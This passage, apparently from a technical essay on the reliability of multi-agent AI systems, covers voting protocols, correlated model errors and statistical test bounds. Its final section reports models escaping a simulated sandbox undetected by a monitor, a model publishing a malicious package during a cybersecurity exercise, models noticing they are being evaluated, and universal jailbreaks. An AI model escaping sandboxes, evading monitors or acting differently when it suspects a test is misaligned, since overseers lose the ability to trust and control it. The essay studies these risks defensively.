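All these figures assume that faults are independent. Frank and colleagues make this assumption to keep their calculations simple, although they stress elsewhere that real faults cluster and describe modelling correlated faults as an open challenge. The assumption matters because a single cause that misled all five agents once in 10,000 decisions would produce about ten times as many errors as the five agents make independently. Frank and colleagues also warn that overly optimistic fault curves could cause a system to fail in use.

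### Random quorums against hostile members

Another way to use probability is to still assume hostile members but make the protocol random. Malkhi, Reiter and colleagues proposed *probabilistic quorums*, small random sets of members that overlap with high probability rather than with certainty. Two sets of 20 drawn at random from 100 members share four members on average, and share none only about once in 150 draws.

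*Probabilistic Byzantine Fault Tolerance (Extended Version)* (Avelãs, Heydari and colleagues, 2024) presents ProBFT, a full protocol built on this idea. As in PBFT, fewer than a third of the members may be Byzantine, and they may collude. ProBFT also keeps PBFT's leader and two rounds of confirmations, but each member sends its confirmations to a random sample of the others instead of to all of them. A member completes a round once it has received enough matching confirmations. The threshold is a small multiple of the square root of n, the number of members. For 100 members it can be 20, whereas PBFT requires 67.

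If a hostile member could choose who receives its messages, it could concentrate them on a few targets. ProBFT prevents this with a *verifiable random function*, a cryptographic procedure that uses each member's secret key to draw its sample of recipients and produces a proof that others can check. Hostile members also cannot predict who will receive correct members' messages.

The most dangerous leader is one that equivocates. Avelãs and colleagues find that its best strategy is to divide the correct members into two equal halves, send each half a different proposal, and have the hostile members support both. The attack succeeds only if members in both halves collect enough confirmations in two successive rounds. Any correct member that receives both proposals stops and alerts the rest. The probability that the group contradicts itself shrinks exponentially with the square root of n, and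 every correct member eventually decides with probability 1.

According to the paper, ProBFT needs 18% to 25% of the messages that PBFT needs, but its formula gives that saving only in groups of about 200 or more. With the same settings, it saves nothing in groups of fewer than about 14. In a group of four agents, the quorum of twice the square root of the group's size is four, so every member would have to confirm. Probabilistic quorums are therefore of little use to the small teams that most companies deploy, though they could suit a network of hundreds of agents.

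Frank and colleagues assume that faults are random, so the probabilities in their model are failure rates that a designer has to measure. In ProBFT, the probabilities come from the protocol's own random choices. An attacker may pick which members to corrupt but cannot foresee the choices the protocol then makes. ProBFT's guarantee requires only a limit on the number of hostile members, not failure rates.

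An example from Frank and colleagues shows why this difference matters. In a group of 100, PBFT needs 34 members to ask for a new leader, so that at least one of them is correct even if 33 are Byzantine. If each member fails independently 1% of the time, a random five would be enough, because all five would be faulty only once in ten billion draws. But if an attacker controls 33 members, a random five are all hostile about once in 317 draws. And if any five members could trigger the change, the attacker could do so at will with five of the members it controls.

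A team of agents can use the protective kind of randomness without running ProBFT. Suppose the payments company keeps a pool of 20 agents, four of them hijacked, and a trusted program randomly draws a panel for each change only after someone has submitted it. Hijacked agents would form a majority on 8.8% of panels of three and 0.7% of panels of seven. If the company always used the same three agents, the attacker could win every vote by hijacking just two of them.

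ProBFT's guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses which members to corrupt before the protocol begins and cannot delay messages according to who sent them. The random draw does not protect against an attacker who can hijack agents after seeing which ones are on the panel.

Older *randomised consensus* protocols, such as Ben-Or's from 1983, also make random choices, but only to guarantee that the group eventually reaches a decision when message delays have no limit. Chance affects how long the decision takes, but safety is still certain.

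### How failures accumulate over a task

To model agents probabilistically, developers need to know how an agent's failure rate changes as tasks get longer. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human needs for the task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. An agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that for each minute of human work in the task it has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. If h is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

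(1/2)^(t/h).

This is the law of radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes day-long tasks half the time completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time. The agent succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks about a seventh of h long, and 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth of h long. With a half-life of one hour, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

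Ord suggested that long tasks behave like chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Evidence from other tasks roughly fits this. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes declining accuracy on several long calculations to small random errors that accumulate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tries the same exponential formula on a set of mathematical programming problems and finds that real models come surprisingly close to it.

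The fit to METR's own data is less exact. A constant hazard implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%. METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that the hazard fell for every model. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

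The correction makes very reliable performance harder to predict. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the task length for 99% success under the Weibull curve is one twentieth of METR's estimate. Designers who need 99% reliability can't tell from these data which figure to use.

Even the falling hazard may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest, with a constant hazard in both groups. Its overall success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The overall hazard is much lower after the first hour, but only because the agent has already failed nearly all of the difficult tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards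 of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot rule it out, because a curve that appears to show a falling hazard is also compatible with a constant or rising hazard within each task.

Running each task several times provides more information, because repeated runs of the same task agree more often when tasks differ widely in difficulty. Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and signs of a rising one for some of the strongest models. This interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task.

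Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less accurate on its first 48 steps when the chain had 96. For both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial and the models fairly small, but the results show that an agent's error rate on a step can depend on the task around it. A developer who multiplies success rates measured on short tasks may therefore underestimate how often long ones fail.

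### A million steps by voting

If long tasks make individual steps harder, one remedy is to give the model one step at a time and vote on each. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that errs once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of making them all correctly.

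MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software collects the answers and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes, a rule known as *first-to-ahead-by-k*.

Let r be the probability that a single answer is right, and suppose that all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for the vote. The right answer then wins with probability

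r^k / (r^k + (1 − r)^k).

If r is 0.999 and k is 2, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so MAKER would finish the puzzle without an error about a third of the time. With k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model, and the system made every move correctly.

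The required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of model calls grows in proportion to s × ln s. At r = 0.999, each extra vote of lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Each step takes roughly k / (2r − 1) calls, or about three at r = 0.999. With a weaker model at r = 0.6, a 95% chance of solving the same puzzle would take a lead of 42 votes and about 210 calls per move.

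The formula assumes that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested for independence by having the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, more steps had two wrong answers in the first two votes than independence would predict. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, a method called *red-flagging*. When answers exceeded about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten. Even with red-flagging, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

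The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Its steps are nearly identical in difficulty, each has a single right answer that software can compare exactly, and a short description of the disks contains everything the model needs. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Most office tasks lack at least one of these features, and Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet known which tasks can't easily be broken into such small steps.

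The voters also did not communicate with one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy" and distinguishes it from debate, in which agents read one another's arguments and an agent that is confidently wrong can persuade the rest.

The puzzle also involved no hostile agents. Requiring a lead of three votes protects strongly against random errors that occur once in 1,000 answers, but three colluding voters who answer first can defeat it every time. MAKER is good evidence that a group can be extremely reliable without Byzantine protocols when its members only make mistakes.

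### Steps on which the majority is wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested step-by-step voting on a less regular puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping them past each other, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy. With 11 pieces on each side, or 143 moves, the model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of attempts without voting and 76% with voting that required a three-vote lead. With 13 pieces on each side, or 195 moves, the voting method failed, although it had completed a million moves of the more regular puzzle.

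The average error rate does not explain this, since o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves. On a few hard moves, however, it was wrong more than half the time. Once r falls below 0.5, requiring a larger lead makes the right move less likely to win. If the model is right 40% of the time, a three-vote lead selects the right move in 23% of cases and a ten-vote lead in 2%. Because each call received only the current position, no later step could correct the mistake.

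Pushkin and Abbé had more success with a method called LEAD. When the first answers disagree, LEAD has the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then counts what those plans imply for the current move. A bad move often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. LEAD solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of attempts. It still accepts a move without further checks if the first answers are unanimous, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The hard moves differed between models, which suggests that a mixed group of voters could also help.

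A developer therefore needs to know how an agent's errors are distributed across tasks, as well as how many it makes. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One has an 80% chance of success on every task, and the other always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. A majority vote over three independent runs raises the first agent's success rate to about 90% and leaves the second's at 80%.

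Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a way to tell such agents apart. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of customer service, with five attempts at each task. One of their twelve measures is *outcome consistency*. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability r, it is

(2r − 1)².

The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if its chances are even. The first agent in the example scores 0.36 and the second scores 1.

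Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues treat inconsistency as a defect, which it is for someone who relies on a single agent. For a group that votes, it is partly useful, because voting can help when an agent fails a task on one attempt and succeeds on the next, provided that it succeeds more often than it fails. The agents also remained sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. Meyerson and colleagues suggest exploiting this by giving each voter a differently worded prompt, so that fewer of them make the same mistake.

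A failure probability also treats every failure as equally bad. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety scores out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would look good on average. The payments company would need separate rates for a rejected refund and a deleted database, and the second is harder to estimate because it is so rare. If an agent deletes no databases in 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

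Rabanser and colleagues measured only the effects of natural variation and accidental faults, not adversarial attacks. Their rates can therefore supply failure probabilities for agents that make mistakes, but not for agents that someone is trying to hijack.

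## Failures shared by copies of the same model

Five copies of one language model have identical weights, so a proposed change that fools one of them may well fool the other four. Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several components fail together. Such failures undermine the usual calculations of voting reliability, which assume that agents err independently. MAKER could rely on those calculations because its model made few systematic mistakes on a very regular puzzle.

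### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

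Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked alone from one specification, which the researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The 27 programs then ran on the same million simulated cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

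Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and each of these shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students named similar parts as the most difficult.

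Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose the method, and several of his former students called the programs casual classroom work, too small and too little tested. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed in only 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than any the critics had published. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and the group also rejected independence.

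That shows the critics were wrong on the narrow question, but voting can still help. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs failed in about 0.004% of cases, far less often than single programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independent failures may overstate the benefit.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Twenty-three models, spread across five coding-agent products, each wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the resulting 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. More than half of those 48 never failed in a million cases, but two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The main mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs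 computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting reduced the average from 387 failures per single program to 131 per group of three. But 68% of the groups never failed, and the others failed about 416 times each, close to the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile for failures. Voting removed rare mistakes, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times, but did almost nothing for groups in which most programs made the common mistake.

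### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, two wrong models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even if their companies and architectures differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports 2026 results from a legal test in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

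Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, but shared errors make a group's vote less reliable whatever their cause. When the only votes are "apply" and "reject", two agents that are wrong about the same change always give the same wrong answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same changes. Researchers usually express this as a correlation, which is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

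Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. For k voters with an average correlation of ρ, it gives

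k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

However large k becomes, a panel with this correlation could never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. The panel was worth a similarly low 2.0 votes on a different test, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

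In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. Some of these failures may be marking errors, since Chen warns that automatic marking depends on how the software extracts an answer. Question format also affects how often all the models fail. At least one model was right on each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but every model failed on the same ten of those questions when the models had to write their own answers.

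Copies of a single model can share an error even when their answers vary almost independently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 models. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average for the question, but the average could be far from the truth, and repeating the question does not correct it. The averages of different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme values.

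Asking the same model repeatedly removes its random errors but not the ones it makes consistently. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model settled on a wrong answer in 42% to 60% of cases on a benchmark of difficult science questions. A calculation that assumed the same error rate for every question predicted 0.6% or less in three of the four settings.

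### Seven agents with one shared cause

Suppose that the payments company uses seven copies of a model, that each copy misjudges 10% of changes, and that the majority decides. If the errors are independent, the probability that four or more copies are wrong is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027,

or 0.27%. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a type of log message that the model always misreads, makes all seven wrong on 2% of changes. For each copy to keep its overall error rate of 10%, it must err by itself on about 8.2% of the other changes. A majority of the copies then errs by chance on only 0.13% of those, so the total is

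0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.021.

The majority is now wrong 2.1% of the time, almost eight times as often. At 1,000 decisions a day, that is 21 wrong decisions instead of about three. Testing the copies one at a time would have shown a 10% error rate in both cases.

| Copies | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
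| 7 | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Voting still removes most of the errors that copies make independently. But going from seven copies to 21 triples the cost of running them and removes almost no additional errors.

The correlation between any two copies in this example is only 0.18, less than half of what Kohli measured. But correlations between pairs are a poor guide to the risk. If a random three of the seven agents instead erred together on 23.3% of changes, and none erred on the rest, each agent would still be wrong 10% of the time and the correlation would be higher, at 0.26, yet the majority would never be wrong. In Chen's data, the pairwise correlations underestimated the risk. A standard statistical model fitted to all of them predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate. An operator therefore has to measure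 how often the whole group fails.

### The Honest Quorum Problem

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how such a failure affects a Byzantine protocol. In its example, an operator proposes to expand a software account's access from reading information to changing a live system. Several agents receive the same request and evidence. Each signs one vote and sends that same vote to everyone on time, so all of them are "honest" in the sense that they follow the voting protocol. A quorum still approves the change, which breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system isolated from one another.

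The standard proofs do not cover this case, because they assume that every member outside the f faulty ones judges correctly. Counting the votes differently doesn't help. The same set of signed approvals could accompany a good change or a bad one, so a rule based only on votes must treat both alike (He and Yu). To exclude bad changes, the group needs additional information, such as a trusted check of the change itself or a justified limit on how many agents will wrongly approve it together.

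Their *common-mode floor* shows why more copies are no substitute. The proof takes two lines:

Let A be the event that the group approves a wrong change, and let C be the event that a shared cause makes a quorum of copies approve the same wrong change.

Whenever C happens, A happens too, so P(A) ≥ P(C), however many more copies join the group.

In the seven-agent example, P(C) is 2%. A stricter quorum would not reduce it, because all seven copies approve when the shared cause occurs, which meets even a unanimity rule. The company has to make the shared cause rarer or require approval from something the cause does not affect.

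These results count against both sides of the dispute over Byzantine assumptions. Critics are right that developers can measure failure rates, but a designer who multiplies individual rates would predict 0.27% when the actual rate is 2.1%. The Byzantine model with a small f is also too optimistic about how many members are correct. A group of seven tolerates two faulty members, and the shared cause makes all seven faulty at once. Raising f by adding more copies doesn't help, because the protocol needs more than two-thirds of the group to be correct and the shared cause makes every copy faulty. The model's pessimism about what a faulty agent might do is irrelevant here, since no copy lies or equivocates.

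A group of four agents, each running on a different model, could survive the complete failure of any one model, but only if the models do not fail together.

### Mixing vendors, prompts and tools

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of variety at once. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. The study then compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. The table gives the share of that improvement achieved by groups of five programs.

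| What varies | Same for all five programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models nearly doubled the benefit of voting, but mixing prompts hardly changed it. Even the mixed-model groups got less than half the benefit they would have had if their programs failed independently. Shared failures were also more common on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, where a second opinion would be especially useful. Groups built from one model were right more often overall, 94% of the time compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because more of their programs came from the stronger models.

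The quality of the members can matter more than their variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship for two reviewers. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a share of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to read 15 models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two agents that each approve 10% of bad changes, that would reduce joint approvals from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 7% would help more, reducing joint approvals to 2.8%. In the tests, pairing different families lowered joint acceptance of false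 claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly.

Weak members can make a mixed group worse than its best member. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen found that, on the harder of two sets of questions, a vote among three models of unequal quality was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. When the models were of similar quality, however, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best model by about 2.7 points.

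Some results look much better for diversity. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with different models and different personas (roles assigned in the prompt) outperformed 16 identical agents. Different personas also helped by themselves, contrary to what Nogueira and colleagues found for prompts in programming. But 16 identical agents are a weak baseline. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between different models. By the formula Kohli used, 16 voters with a correlation of 0.80 are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, while two voters with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to 1.4.

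Vendor names do not reliably show which models differ. In Chen's broader set of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Correlation also varies by task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) finds correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranging from −0.45 on one task to 0.50 on another. Selecting models for measured differences modestly reduces errors. On seven benchmarks, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports 14.4 wrong answers per 100 from groups selected this way, compared with 15.4 from similar groups that answered the same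 number of questions.

A company would therefore have to measure shared errors on its own changes, which normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by asking each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. With the models' general tendency to say yes removed, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It cannot detect the shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

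Diversity also tends to disappear when agents talk to each other. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that interacting agents converge and then miss the same problems, such as security flaws in code. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debating teams that mixed two models did worse than teams made up only of the better model in six of eight comparisons. The payments company would do better to collect each agent's vote before the agents can read one another's reasoning.

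Changing the tools around a model gives limited protection. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. When the same coding-agent product wrote both programs, 65% of pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% when different products wrote them. Every program followed the same specification, and some of the shared failures came from an ambiguity in its wording. Shape of Code notes that people have often blamed shared specifications for such failures but reports no known published study that tests this. Agents from four vendors that all read the same misleading test report may approve the same bad change, so having one of them run its own tests could help.

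## How far test results bind a hijacked or misaligned agent

Testing agents as a group shows how often they fail together, but only under test conditions. Defenders of worst-case design argue that operators can learn little from such measurements about an agent that someone has hijacked or that pursues its own goals. Their argument has four premises. Testing can rule out only failure rates above a certain limit. That limit holds only if real use resembles the test, and an attacker will look for inputs that the test left out. A misaligned agent may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Finally, if nobody can defend a probability of failure, designers should guard against the worst one that remains possible.

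### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that an agent approves a harmful change with probability p, and that the payments company runs N independent trials without seeing it happen. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N.

The 3 in the 3/N bound is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million decisions. A single failure during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

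Littlewood and Strigini (1993) expressed the same limit as odds in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A tester who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate, and then sees a long run without failures, should give only even odds that a second run of the same length will also be free of failures. They were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, for which the target was fewer than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They accepted that a good development process or the record of similar products also counts as evidence, but doubted that it could add enough to show that a system met such a target.

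Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also ruled out testing two programs separately, showing that each fails less than once in 1,000 cases, and multiplying the rates to get one in a million. This calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, which they may not. Confirming by testing that joint failures are that rare would take about three million joint trials, as many as testing a single program to the same standard.

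Critics can reply that few agents need to be as reliable as an aircraft. The payments company's target for its irreversible actions was less than one wrong decision in 73,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 219,000 trials without an error. At $0.50 each, they would cost roughly $110,000, which a large company could afford, although it would have to pay again for each new version of the model. It would be harder to find 219,000 realistic changes for which someone already knows the right answer.

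The company also has to notice failures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted how often models cheated in its evaluations, but it treats the counts as lower bounds because its monitor might miss some cases. If a monitor catches only a share d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after N apparently clean trials rises to 3/(dN).

UK AISI has since had models try to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without an alert, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. The rate for earlier models was below 15%. A monitor that misses 45% of attempts has a d of at most 0.55, so the bound after 3,000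 trials would be at least 0.18% instead of 0.1%.

That correction is small, but it assumes that the monitor catches some failures of every kind. More trials won't help if the monitor misses one kind completely.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An *average-case guarantee* limits how often an agent fails on inputs drawn at random from some distribution D, such as last year's change requests. A *uniform guarantee* limits the failure rate on every input separately. In symbols, for a limit ε:

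Average case: P(failure on x) ≤ ε, when x is drawn from D.

Uniform: P(failure on x) ≤ ε, for every possible x.

Random testing supports only the average-case guarantee. Suppose the agent approves any change request that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. A test of 3,000 random requests will miss the phrase 97% of the time, but an attacker who knows it will succeed on every attempt.

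An attacker first has to find an input that makes the agent fail, but this may take no more trials than the original testing did. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who tries 3,000 inputs of the same kind has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If the model is publicly available, the attacker can search through their own account and then send the company only the successful input.

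Ordinary differences between testing and use are easier to allow for. If each input is at most K times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in testing. A new line of business might make some requests ten times as common, which would raise a bound of 0.1% to 1%. K has no useful limit for an attacker, who can send one rare input again and again.

Tests by skilled attackers support the premise, but they also show progress. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, had grown about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

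Critics of worst-case assumptions can cite the second finding, because hours of expert work cost money and many decisions are not worth that much to an attacker. A company could rate an agent by how long it withstands a skilled team, as manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar's tools. This rating would measure resistance to deliberate attack, which an average error rate leaves out, but it would be out of date as soon as someone published a faster method.

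Attacker-chosen inputs also make it harder to rely on the Byzantine limit of one faulty agent in four, because the same phrase may hijack every copy of a model, and hijacking can spread from one agent to another. A guarantee that covers every input is more realistic for the software around the agents than for the agents themselves. CaMeL's limits on tools, for example, hold whatever the outside text contains.

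Even without an attacker, an average can be a poor guide to how a model behaves under rare conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an investigation of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

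Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But when it recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, the model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The two rates are compatible because few of the transcripts offered a comparable opportunity. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed this risk, and none had included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

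After the incidents, however, Anthropic could build the missing test, and newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful action in about 30% of runs. Testing can therefore give a useful estimate of how often models act harmfully under a dangerous condition, provided someone has thought of the condition or already seen it cause harm.

### Agents that suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

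The 3/N bound assumes that trials are a fair sample of how the agent behaves in use, and the 96% figure casts doubt on that. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 trials and considers in 96% of them that it might be in a test. If it may behave differently when this doesn't occur to it, only the other 120 trials show how it behaves then. The bound for that behaviour is 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% bound from all 3,000 trials.

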